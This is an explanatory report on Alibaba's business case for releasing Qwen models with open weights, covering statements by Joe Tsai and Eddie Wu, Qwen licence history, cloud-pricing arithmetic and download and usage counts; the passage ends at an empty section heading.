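# Alibaba's open-weights Qwen strategy and the cloud business case for it

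## How Alibaba says free models earn it money

Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce company, develops a family of AI models called Qwen and runs Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power. Since August 2023, Alibaba has let anyone download and run many of the Qwen models for free. Such models are costly to train, but Alibaba's leaders say the cloud business brings the money back, because people who use Qwen need machines to run it on and enough of them will pay Alibaba for those machines.

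### What Alibaba gives away and what it sells

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Open weights are weights that the developer publishes for download, whatever the licence says. Anyone who downloads Qwen's weights can run the model on their own machines without Alibaba's help or knowledge. Alibaba and much of the press prefer the term "open source", which slightly overstates what is released. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?*, a magazine article of January 2026, notes that developers of open-weight models hold back the training data and the source code. The developer of a closed model also keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through an app or a paid interface.

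A free model still costs money to run. Running a trained model, called inference, uses chips for every request. Sellers bill for inference by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and charge more for each token the model generates than for each token the customer sends.

On the November 2025 earnings call, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described several ways the company can earn money from AI. The transcript is in MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2025), whose title follows Alibaba's fiscal year; the call covered the September quarter of 2025. Alibaba rents some servers directly to customers for training or inference. Others run Bailian, its platform for hosted models, where customers pay by the token without handling the model weights. Company documents call this model-as-a-service. The rest run Alibaba's own apps, and Wu wants to sell memberships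 for some of them. Alibaba also sells ordinary cloud products, such as storage and security, which companies running AI tend to need.

### What Tsai and Wu have said

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, usually begins his case for free models with the spread of AI. In Singapore in March 2025, according to Alibaba (2025), he said that freely available models let anyone build applications, including ones the large technology companies would not think of. On 11 June 2025 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said that opening the models "democratises the usage of AI" and will "proliferate applications". ARPU's *Why Alibaba Is Giving Away Its Advanced AI Models for Free* quotes these remarks and adds its own comparison with a company that gives away razors to sell blades. China Daily (2025) reports that Tsai said at the same event that Alibaba had opened the smaller versions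 of its models, so he may have been referring to those.

At the University of Hong Kong on 5 November 2025, Tsai explained more directly where the revenue comes from. Lahiri (2026), in *Why Alibaba's Open-Source AI Strategy Is Winning Big*, reports him stressing that the group earns nothing directly from AI itself. "We run a cloud computing business," he said, and people who run AI and "happen to want to use Alibaba Cloud" will find a whole range of products there, though nothing obliges them to use it. The university's own report, HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth* (2025), focuses instead on the public benefit and on his view that adoption is a better measure of AI's success than sophistication.

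Joe Tsai gave his fullest explanation in February 2026 at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he distinguished between firms that only build open models, which struggle to charge for something they have given away, and "full-stack" firms, which can also earn money from their own cloud services and applications. He said Alibaba makes money because "people are training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". "Their models" could include models unrelated to Qwen, so the statement doesn't show that free Qwen weights brought these customers to Alibaba's cloud.

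Tsai's other example of a full-stack firm was Google, which keeps the weights of Gemini, its main model family, closed. So owning a cloud makes it affordable to give a model away, but not necessary. Tsai has also been less sure than the Dubai speech suggests about which layer will end up with the profits. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) reports that he said at VivaTech in June 2026 that companies which only build models seem to collect much of the value now but may not do so over time, and that Alibaba was investing in every layer because it was too early to tell. That is a reasonable hedge, but it is weaker than a claim that the cloud will pay for the models.

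Wu made a more exact claim about Qwen users on the May 2025 earnings call. Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud Q4 growth strong as Qwen, AI workloads extend reach* quotes him on edge models, which are small enough to run on a customer's own device. He said they do little for the cloud business directly, but customers who use them often need cloud computing too, and the small models work well alongside the large ones Alibaba hosts. His claim about customers is testable in principle, but he gave no figure for how often edge-model users also need cloud computing.

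In September 2025, at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara conference in Hangzhou, he said that large models would be the next operating system, a "super AI cloud" the next computer, and tokens the electricity of the AI world. KrASIA, a business news site, wrote that the open-source push had "already translated into revenue". The reporter drew that conclusion, citing growth in cloud sales as a whole.

On the November 2025 call, neither Wu nor his finance chief mentioned open weights. Wu said Alibaba must keep training better models because they bring customers and valuable uses to its infrastructure. That reasoning would apply equally if Alibaba published none of its models. A year later, his argument was mainly about computing capacity. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that he said on the November 2026 call that Chinese-made computing power, including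 Alibaba's own chips, would become the main engine of the cloud's revenue growth.

### The argument in three steps

Put together, the statements make an argument that neither man has set out in quite this form:

1. Free weights make Qwen widely used.
2. Enough of those users buy computing or paid models from Alibaba Cloud.
3. The profit on those sales repays the cost.

The opening claim holds only if Qwen is popular because people can download it. That is plausible, and Alibaba can point to many downloads and derivative models (models others have made by adapting Qwen). But a good model at a low price might have become popular through a hosted service alone.

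The move from users to buyers asks for more. Some users have machines of their own, and others will choose a different cloud. Of those who do come to Alibaba, some would have come anyway, and the free weights deserve no credit for them. There is also a limit that has nothing to do with persuasion. Wu said in November 2025 that Alibaba could not install servers as fast as orders came in, and that he expected AI hardware to stay scarce for about three years. While that lasts, one more interested developer lengthens the queue and adds little revenue. (A queue does have its uses. Wu said that customers who buy storage, data tools and the rest get priority over those who merely rent a chip, so more demand lets Alibaba pick the better business.)

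Alibaba pays for training whether or not it publishes the weights, so it can ignore that cost when deciding whether to publish. Publishing is profitable if the customers whom the free weights attract bring in more profit than Alibaba loses from users who would have paid for a closed model. For Qwen as a whole to be profitable, the cloud profit it brings in must also cover training.

Alibaba's accounts make it hard to check whether free models earn it money. The company reports its model laboratory and the Qwen apps in a segment separate from the cloud (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*), so the cloud's reported profit leaves out much of what Qwen costs. In November 2025, Wu said nobody could yet estimate how much revenue each yuan of capital spending would bring, because servers earn different margins in different uses. Elsewhere, according to 饶, he has said that spending must come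 first and that Alibaba expects to recover its investment in AI computing within three years. That forecast is about data centres and chips, and it could come true even if every Qwen model were closed.

Alibaba can at least afford to wait for its free models to earn money because, unlike a firm that only builds models, it has another business to fund the work. Tsai told an audience in Turin in October 2026 that e-commerce supplies about $25 billion a year in free cash flow for the AI effort (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*).

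### One firm and four ways to run Qwen

Take a firm that sends one billion tokens a month to Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship of August 2026, and gets 200 million back. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, gives the price outside China as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. On Alibaba's hosted service the monthly bill is therefore

1,000 × $2 + 200 × $6 = $3,200.

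In China, where the rates are 12 and 36 yuan, the bill would be 19,200 yuan. Many real bills would be lower, because Alibaba charges overseas users only $0.25 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and still holds in memory. If half the firm's input qualified for that rate, its overseas bill would be $2,325.

The firm could instead rent chips from Alibaba and run the downloaded weights on them, paying by the hour whether or not the chips were in use. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights, which at one byte each fill 2.4 terabytes of memory, so running it takes many chips. If it took sixteen large chips at $2 an hour each, figures used here only for illustration, the rent for a 730-hour month would be $23,360, about seven times the hosted bill. That would be a foolish choice for a firm of this size, but it might make sense for one with ten times the traffic if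 the same sixteen chips could handle the load. A firm that wants to train the model further on private data may have to rent chips regardless of its traffic.

| How the firm runs Qwen3.8-Max | What Alibaba takes in each month |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's hosted service | $3,200 |
| Downloaded weights on chips rented from Alibaba | $23,360, on the assumptions above |
| Downloaded weights on the firm's own machines | Nothing for the computing |
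| A rival cloud that hosts the weights | Nothing for the computing |

The first two amounts are revenue, and Alibaba still has to pay for chips and electricity out of them. The two zeros also need qualifying, because the terms of an August 2026 licence depend on the user's revenue and may bring in some money from larger companies. Before that licence, in June 2026, Tsai told the VivaTech audience that once you download Qwen, it has nothing more to do with Alibaba: "We have to figure out how we charge for it ..." (*Joe Tsai on the Future of AI*, 2026).

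The same numbers show what publishing the weights puts at risk. Suppose a hundred such firms would have paid for the hosted service had the model stayed closed, and thirty of them leave once they can download it. Alibaba loses $96,000 a month in sales and needs thirty new customers of the same size, brought in by the free weights, just to get back to where it was. (With servers short it may lose less than that, because it can sell the freed capacity to somebody in the queue.)

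### The rival clouds

The last row of the table contains the main objection to this strategy. Because open weights can run anywhere, any cloud company with enough chips can download Qwen and sell it by the token without having to recover any training costs. Alibaba would then be paying to develop a product for its competitors. Tsai doesn't deny this possibility. In the VivaTech transcript he brings up, unprompted, the new inference platforms that offer customers a choice of models, including Qwen.

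The usual reply is that a developer's own cloud may run its models first, best or most cheaply. There is evidence for the first of these. Alibaba opened its paid service for Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, and Zhang reports that it promised the weights for the following week, so it planned to have the model to itself for about a week. That has some value with customers who want the newest model immediately, but it seems unlikely to support a large business.

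The evidence for "best" is mostly Tsai's word. He said at VivaTech that Alibaba develops its infrastructure "hand-in-glove with the model" and that it is among the most efficient for training. This is a seller's description with no measurement behind it, and it offers little evidence about inference, which is what a rival host would sell. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports Wu's announcement in November 2026 that the next Qwen was in training on Alibaba's own chips. That makes the joint design more believable, but it doesn't show whether customers get faster or more reliable answers from Alibaba than from another host of the same weights.

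The "cheapest" claim has the least support. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8 costs less to use than foreign models of similar ability, but the relevant comparison is of price and speed between two clouds running identical weights. Neither Tsai nor Wu has offered one in making the case.

Habit may help Alibaba more than any of this. A company that already keeps its data on Alibaba Cloud has a good reason to run Qwen there even if another host is slightly cheaper. Alibaba has many such customers in China, where it held 35.8% of the AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than the next three providers together, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by KrASIA. Its position abroad is weaker. BMW and Siemens, the German manufacturers Tsai likes to mention, are Alibaba Cloud customers in their Chinese operations. According to Constantin's summary of his Turin talk, Tsai recommends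 that Europeans use open models trained on European data and run on European infrastructure. A firm that did this on its own machines would pay Alibaba nothing for computing. In June, Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of AI* (2026) announced the launch of a cloud region in France, the company's third in Europe after Germany and the United Kingdom, and Alibaba would presumably prefer that such a firm use it.

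## Which Qwen models Alibaba has opened, closed and charged for

For most of Qwen's history, Alibaba has not published the weights of its best models. It has usually given away the smaller models and sold the largest ones through its own service. If Alibaba were sure that free weights bring enough customers to its cloud, it would have good reason to publish its best models too, since those attract the most attention.

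### From a custom licence to Apache 2.0

Alibaba published the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) in August 2023 and of a 72B model that December. Alibaba wrote its own licence for both, which allowed commercial use but required companies whose products had more than 100 million monthly active users to ask for permission. The September 2024 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT* still includes this clause. It affected only companies on the scale of Tencent, so a small cloud company could sell access to Qwen and stay well below the limit.

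A 1.8B model, also from December 2023, had a research-only licence, which ruled out commercial use. For the next generation, Qwen2 of June 2024, Alibaba switched every model except the 72B to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify or resell the model without asking. The 72B model kept the custom licence. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, a user called migtissera asked in *Licence?* which of the two licences applied and learned of the split from the reply. In September 2024, Alibaba released Qwen2.5 with the custom licence for 72B and Apache 2.0 for 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B. But it limited the 3B model to research, so size alone doesn't explain which licence each model got.

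In April 2025 Alibaba dropped the special terms and released the whole Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 235B parameters, under Apache 2.0. It described all the models as open source (Fortune, 2025). Competition probably influenced this more than any new thinking about the cloud. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, trace the permissive Chinese licences of 2025 to DeepSeek, a rival Chinese developer that had released its R1 model under the equally permissive MIT licence.

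For about five months, every Qwen3 model had open weights. In September 2025 Alibaba added Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters, and did not release its weights. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January. The Max models are the largest and strongest of each generation, and the ones customers are most likely to pay for.

Alibaba was more generous with Qwen3.5. According to its list of releases, the Qwen team released a 397B model on 16 February 2026 and seven smaller models over the next two weeks, all under Apache 2.0. The table shows how quickly that changed. It leaves out specialised models, such as those for coding or audio.

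| Generation | Largest general model opened | Licence for that model | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 72B | Custom, with the 100-million-user clause | Qwen2.5-Max |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | 235B | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-Max |
| Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | 397B | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| Qwen3.6 (April 2026) | 35B | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
| Qwen3.7 (May and June 2026) | None | None | Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus |
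| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 2,400B | Custom, with a separate licence for some sellers | Qwen3.8-Flash and the fuller hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
| Qwen4 (November and December 2026) | 35B | Apache 2.0 | Qwen4-Max |

### The dispute of spring 2026

The largest general model Alibaba opened in February 2026 had 397B parameters, while the largest it opened in April had 35B. Alibaba changed the people in charge between those releases.

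Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a prominent advocate of open weights inside the company, resigned in March. Hui Binyuan, a researcher who worked on coding, also left. That month Eddie Wu announced the Alibaba Token Hub, a new unit he runs that combines the team that trains the models with the businesses that sell them.

The Financial Times reported in April that Zhou Jingren, previously chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, had taken control of the AI division after disagreements over strategy (*China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, on its Chinese site, FT中文网). Senior managers had been pressing Lin about the resources going into open models, and pressed harder after three smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models around the lunar new year that beat Qwen at coding. An unnamed person familiar with Alibaba's strategy complained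 that Lin's team was too focused on benchmark rankings and on open source, which "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". This person said Zhou would fit model development to the company's cloud and revenue goals.

This remark contradicts the second step of Alibaba's argument, that enough Qwen users become cloud customers, and it came about two months after Tsai had made the case for open models in Dubai. It is a single anonymous remark, and the speaker also praised Zhou, so some of it may be office politics. But several people told the newspaper that colleagues had worried about the lack of a clear way to make money from open models. Neither side said how many customers had been won or lost.

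Alibaba said publicly after Lin's departure that it would stay focused on open source, though it declined to comment to the Financial Times. The same unnamed person expected it to keep releasing advanced open models "in some areas". The complaint and the public statement are therefore compatible, and the argument inside Alibaba was probably about which models to open. Duncan Clark, founder of the consultancy BDA, told the newspaper that Alibaba was trying to become the "Google of China", with proprietary models on its own cloud and chips. Tsai had also used Google as his example in Dubai.

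The next releases fit the complaint. In early April, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus as a closed model, available only through its own apps and cloud. Later that month it opened two smaller Qwen3.6 models, with 35B and 27B parameters, under Apache 2.0. Qwen3.7-Max in May and Qwen3.7-Plus in June were both closed, and the Qwen team's list shows no new open weights for sixteen weeks after 22 April.

Qwen3.7-Plus, which Alibaba was selling by June, is the clearest evidence of a change in policy. The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) gives its size as 397B parameters, with 17B used for each token. Alibaba had given away a model with the same dimensions in February.

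### Why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest and strongest open model. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. It published them on 12 August, nine days after opening the paid service. Brand and Lambert call this "a rather surprising turn of events", which it was, given what had happened that spring.

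The timing suggests that Alibaba was responding to competitors. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that while Alibaba held back its best models, Moonshot and Zhipu had been trading the lead among open ones. If free weights are meant to make Qwen widely used, Alibaba had a strong reason to compete for that lead. Its generous licence of April 2025 had also followed a rival's success.

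Alibaba kept some features for its hosted version. According to the Qwen team's download page, the downloadable model accepts only text, and users cannot turn off the long reasoning it does before each answer. It handles 262,144 tokens at a time unless the user extends the limit. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning, handles a million tokens by default and includes built-in tools. The Qwen team recommends the paid service to anyone who would rather not run the model themselves.

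The omissions give Alibaba an advantage over rival clouds, even if they run the model more efficiently. For example, a company that wants Qwen3.8-Max to read scanned invoices has to buy that service from Alibaba.

### Who has to pay for Qwen3.8-Max

In June Tsai said that Alibaba had no way to charge for a model once somebody had downloaded it. Two months later Alibaba had a licence intended to let it do so. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) and Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), the main condition is that a company needs a separate commercial licence if it sells either "model as a service" or an "AI work assistant" and its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve consecutive months. Internal use is exempt. The licence also requires a product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million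 in monthly revenue, to name the model, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

The sources differ on whose revenue counts. DeepLearning.AI describes the $50 million as revenue from services built on the model, whereas eWeek and Forkast describe it as the whole company's revenue. If it is the whole company's, Amazon or Microsoft would need Alibaba's agreement before selling any access to the model. That reading seems more likely, because Moonshot's licence, which Alibaba's closely resembles, counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates together.

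The best guide to the two kinds of business is Qwen Community License 1.0, a related licence that Alibaba applied to another model later in August. It defines model-as-a-service as giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune a model, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Passing requests on to a model that somebody else hosts doesn't count. The licence defines an AI work assistant as a standalone product mainly for coding or office work, and lists Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. Shopping assistants and translation tools fall outside this definition.

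So Alibaba wants payment from companies that compete with its own products. The 2024 licence was mainly concerned with very large apps, and companies that host the models could ignore it. Alibaba now mainly targets those hosts, while a bank of any size can run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without paying.

eWeek reads the arrangement as a funnel in which developers start with a small free model, grow, and then meet the $50 million limit, so that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". That goes too far. A successful retailer or hospital chain would never meet the limit unless it started selling model access or office software. If such a company ends up paying Alibaba, it will more likely be because a model with 2.4 trillion parameters is so hard to run.

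Shortly before the release, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users for a share of the revenue they make from the model. The story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, cites two people familiar with the plans, who said the rate was still under discussion. Neither the published descriptions of the licence nor the text of the sister licence gives a rate, so each seller apparently has to negotiate one.

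Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* requires a model-as-a-service company to have an agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. That threshold is lower than Alibaba's, but Moonshot's licence has no separate clause for work assistants. It doesn't state a rate either, though one of the people who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot asks for up to 30%.

A share of that size would change the earlier example, in which Alibaba lost $96,000 a month when thirty firms left its hosted service. Suppose they all moved to a rival cloud that charged the same prices and paid Alibaba 30%. Alibaba would get back $28,800 a month and would need 21 new customers to replace the rest, instead of thirty. It wouldn't have to run any chips to earn that money, so the effect on profit could be better than the effect on revenue. But 30% is Moonshot's highest reported rate, and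 any firm that moved to its own machines would still pay Alibaba nothing.

Some hosts seem willing to pay. Paddy Srinivasan, who runs the American cloud company DigitalOcean, confirmed to Reuters that his company has a commercial agreement with Moonshot. He said such deals give hosts help running the model well and early access to the next version. A host might reasonably pay for both even if it could download the weights anyway. Reuters did not name any company that had signed with Alibaba.

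### The smaller Qwen3.8 models

Two days after publishing the Qwen3.8-Max weights, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, with no revenue limit. Unlike the much larger Max download, it accepts images and lets the user turn off long reasoning. Alibaba says it can run on a laptop once compressed. DeepLearning.AI reports that it scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of ability, against 58 for Qwen3.8-Max. The model is therefore an excellent advertisement for Qwen, but it also gives some customers a reason not to buy anything else.

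Alibaba has also restricted commercial use of a smaller model. On 26 August it published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125B preview of the design it planned for Qwen4, under the Community License. Unlike the licence for Qwen3.8-Max, this one has no revenue threshold. Any company in the model-as-a-service or work-assistant business needs Alibaba's permission to use the model commercially, except internally. A two-person start-up could therefore sell access to the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship without asking but would need a licence for a model about a twentieth of its size. The stricter terms make more sense if Alibaba was considering how many companies could afford to host each model than if it was protecting its most valuable one, since Flash-Next uses only 6B parameters per token and is much cheaper to run. Users noticed the change at once, and one asked on the model's page why it wasn't under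 Apache 2.0.

Charging may also subject Alibaba to two more documentation duties in Europe, where Tsai has been recommending open models. The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from these duties. The Next Web points out that the exemption isn't meant for components that somebody charges for or otherwise makes money from, so Flash-Next may not qualify.

Other leading Chinese developers are also tightening their terms. Brand and Lambert list Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and note that Google and Meta have instead adopted Apache 2.0 for their open models. A host that dislikes Alibaba's conditions has more alternatives than it had a year earlier.

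### Qwen4-Max and the first open Qwen4 model

On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again with 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The firm with a $3,200 monthly bill for Qwen3.8-Max would pay $2,400 for the same traffic.

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, as it had with Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max. The only exception was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba called the first open release of a Max-class model when it published it. The article's summary describes Qwen4-Max's closed weights as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships, but that is true only of Qwen3.8-Max, the model immediately before it.

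On launch day, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would open the small and mid-size Qwen4 models one after another. The first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence and that the Qwen team says more open models are coming. Alibaba did not promise to open Qwen4-Max, which customers can still use only through Alibaba.

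The new model also shows how soon a restriction can lose its value. Hosts have needed permission to sell Flash-Next since August. A little over three months later, they could get Qwen4-35B-A3B free, with no conditions on who sells it. The new model beat Flash-Next in six of twelve tests, according to the published results described in 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

Over three years, with exceptions, Alibaba has made its small models free and kept the largest for sale or under licence. It loses little revenue by publishing a model that runs on a laptop, because the people who use it are unlikely to rent many chips. A customer for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model needs a data centre, and Alibaba wants to provide it. This approach makes business sense, but it also makes it harder to turn users into buyers. The free and paid models are now mostly different products, so a satisfied user of the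 free one has to want something much larger and then choose Alibaba to supply it. Opening Qwen3.8-Max tested more directly whether users would become buyers, since people could download the same model that Alibaba was selling, or most of it. Alibaba had about three months of results when it decided to keep the next Max model closed.

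## How widely Qwen is used, and what the counts show

In August 2026 Alibaba said that other developers had made more than 300,000 models by adapting Qwen. It had counted 170,000 in September 2025, 180,000 on Hugging Face on 31 October, and over 200,000 in February 2026. But Hugging Face's own count for August 2026 was 151,448, about half of Alibaba's. Both counts can be correct, because the total depends heavily on which models count as derivatives of Qwen.

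### How Hugging Face records a derivative

Someone who uploads an adapted model to Hugging Face can name its parent in a base-model tag. If a student trains Qwen3-8B further on legal questions and enters Qwen3-8B in the tag, the new model counts toward Qwen's total. The total leaves out untagged models and those that companies adapt and keep to themselves, which probably include much of the commercially valuable work. But a hobbyist who compresses one Qwen model in five ways and uploads each version can add five derivatives in an afternoon.

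Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Alibaba's February figure seems to use the broader definition. Alibaba's total then rose by about 100,000 in six months, or about 550 a day, while Hugging Face counted only 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, according to a passage from its August report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba may also be counting models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

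Hugging Face's figures at least agree with one another. If the August total grew by 180 to 210 a day, it would have reached 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) gives the site's autumn count as more than 170,000, a number Alibaba had announced fourteen months earlier.

Even the narrower count may understate Qwen's influence. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other people's models, is one of the largest sources of derivatives on the site. A model built on Unsloth's copy of Qwen is apparently counted as a derivative of Unsloth's model rather than Qwen's.

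*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) applies stricter rules. It tracks about 1,500 language models from the main developers and counts a derivative only if its tag names one of those models and it has had more than five downloads. It excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this method, Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Meta's open Llama family accounted for 11%, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

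February was an unusually good month for Qwen because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the middle of it. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share between May 2025 and March 2026 at 40% or more and growing slowly, which is a safer figure for an ordinary month. That is still about four times the share of Llama or Google's Gemma.

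### From 942 million downloads to 3 billion

Lambert and Brand also count 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, nearly twice Llama's 476 million. Five months later, Alibaba announced a total of more than 3 billion. Qwen had grown quickly, but the two totals also cover different things.

The ATOM figure covers only language models on Hugging Face, not image generators or embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. Lambert and Brand also removed abnormal spikes from the data up to July 2025. Alibaba's figure covers downloads across all platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026).

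Hugging Face's report of 14 August 2026 has a third figure, about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) explains that this excludes ModelScope and other sites. It covers only the first seven months of 2026, when Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's 227 million. The report's rankings include embedding models, so the Qwen total probably does too. (By coincidence, Lambert and Brand give 2.04 billion as the total by March for all the developers they compare. The two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

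The Qwen team had reported 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by mid-January, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding the 2.045 billion, which overlaps slightly in early January, gives roughly 2.7 billion by the end of July. Downloads from other sites and from the first half of August could easily account for the rest of Alibaba's 3 billion.

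| Who counted | Qwen downloads | Period | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen team | 700 million | All time, to January 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Lambert and Brand | 942 million | November 2023 to March 2026 | Tracked language models on Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | 2.045 billion | January to July 2026 | Hugging Face, probably all kinds of model |
| Alibaba | Over 3 billion | All time, to August 2026 | All platforms |

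Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says that Qwen was downloaded 3 billion times in the past six months. This seems to be a mistake, because both eWeek and CCPIT describe the total as cumulative, and other sites would have had to supply about a billion downloads in half a year.

### Why downloads are not customers

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A small software team whose test system fetches a Qwen model fifty times a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month. A bank that fetches the same model once and serves 100,000 employees from its own copy would add only one, even though it would be a far better sales prospect for a cloud provider.

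Downloads come largely from software that people set up long ago and left running, and its automated requests can produce very large totals. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, which describes the August report, says that the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, equal to three quarters of the total for the whole Qwen family. It had only 5,156 likes from users. None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and thirteen dated from 2022.

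Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automation inflates download totals, particularly for small models, but find that downloads still follow the same trends as other measures of use. This reasonably supports using downloads to compare model families, but it helps little in estimating how many people the downloads represent, and even less in estimating how many might pay.

Model size matters more for Alibaba's argument. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track across all developers. The share may be higher for Qwen. Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, as of 23 May 2026, include 27 Qwen models, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters had 88% of the 27 models' combined downloads. This is a rough estimate of Qwen's overall share because the lists omit less popular models. The most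 downloaded Qwen model was a 2B model that can read images, with 207 million downloads, compared with 3.8 million for the 397B model that Alibaba released with open weights in February.

At one byte per parameter, the 2B model's weights take up two gigabytes, so an ordinary laptop can hold them. Many people want to run Qwen that way. According to 华尔街见闻, Qwen models in GGUF, a file format designed mainly for running models locally, get about 39.6 million downloads a month, more than five times as many as Llama. Eddie Wu believes these users also need cloud computing, but the download counts can't show whether they do.

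Among models above 250 billion parameters, which few companies can run without a data centre, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads. Lambert and Brand found that this was the only size class where Qwen lacked a significant lead. This is partly because Alibaba had kept most of its largest models closed. The 397B model did well for its size, with nearly six times as many downloads after 90 days as the tenth-ranked large model had at the same age. Qwen3.8-Max came out too late to be counted, so these figures don't measure demand for a free copy of Alibaba's flagship.

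### Tokens served and models used in research

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosted models, gives a more direct measure of use than download counts because it counts the tokens that models serve. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens served by open models there, and Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, had 27.2%. Qwen had a smaller share than either, despite having far more downloads.

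The OpenRouter data probably understates Qwen's use. Lambert and Brand received figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, and Qwen's traffic may be spread over many models that each fall outside the top ten. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, and they may not resemble a Chinese manufacturer with an Alibaba Cloud contract. Still, these customers use hosted models, as Alibaba hopes its free users will, and they mostly chose models other than Qwen.

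Users of hosted models also switch quickly. Xiaomi released its model in December 2025 and had more than a quarter of the open-model tokens a month later. Llama fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to having no model in the top ten by August, even though Meta was still ahead of Qwen in total downloads. A model family can therefore keep its place in the download rankings long after users of hosted models have left it.

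Qwen does better among scientists. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million research papers for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. It paid particular attention to papers that used a single model family, because using only one reflects a deliberate choice, while a paper comparing ten will naturally include Qwen.

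In the first half of 2026, Qwen was the choice in 22.0% of these single-family papers, compared with 44.2% for OpenAI's GPT models and 8.6% for Llama. Among the papers that used an open-weight family, Qwen's share was 49.9%. These shares are good evidence that people do serious work with Qwen, and automated downloads can't inflate them.

Use is concentrated in China, however. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. That may suit Alibaba, whose cloud business is strongest there. But the study doesn't track whose hardware the models ran on, and a university with its own computing cluster has little reason to rent cloud computing.

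### Who is known to use Qwen

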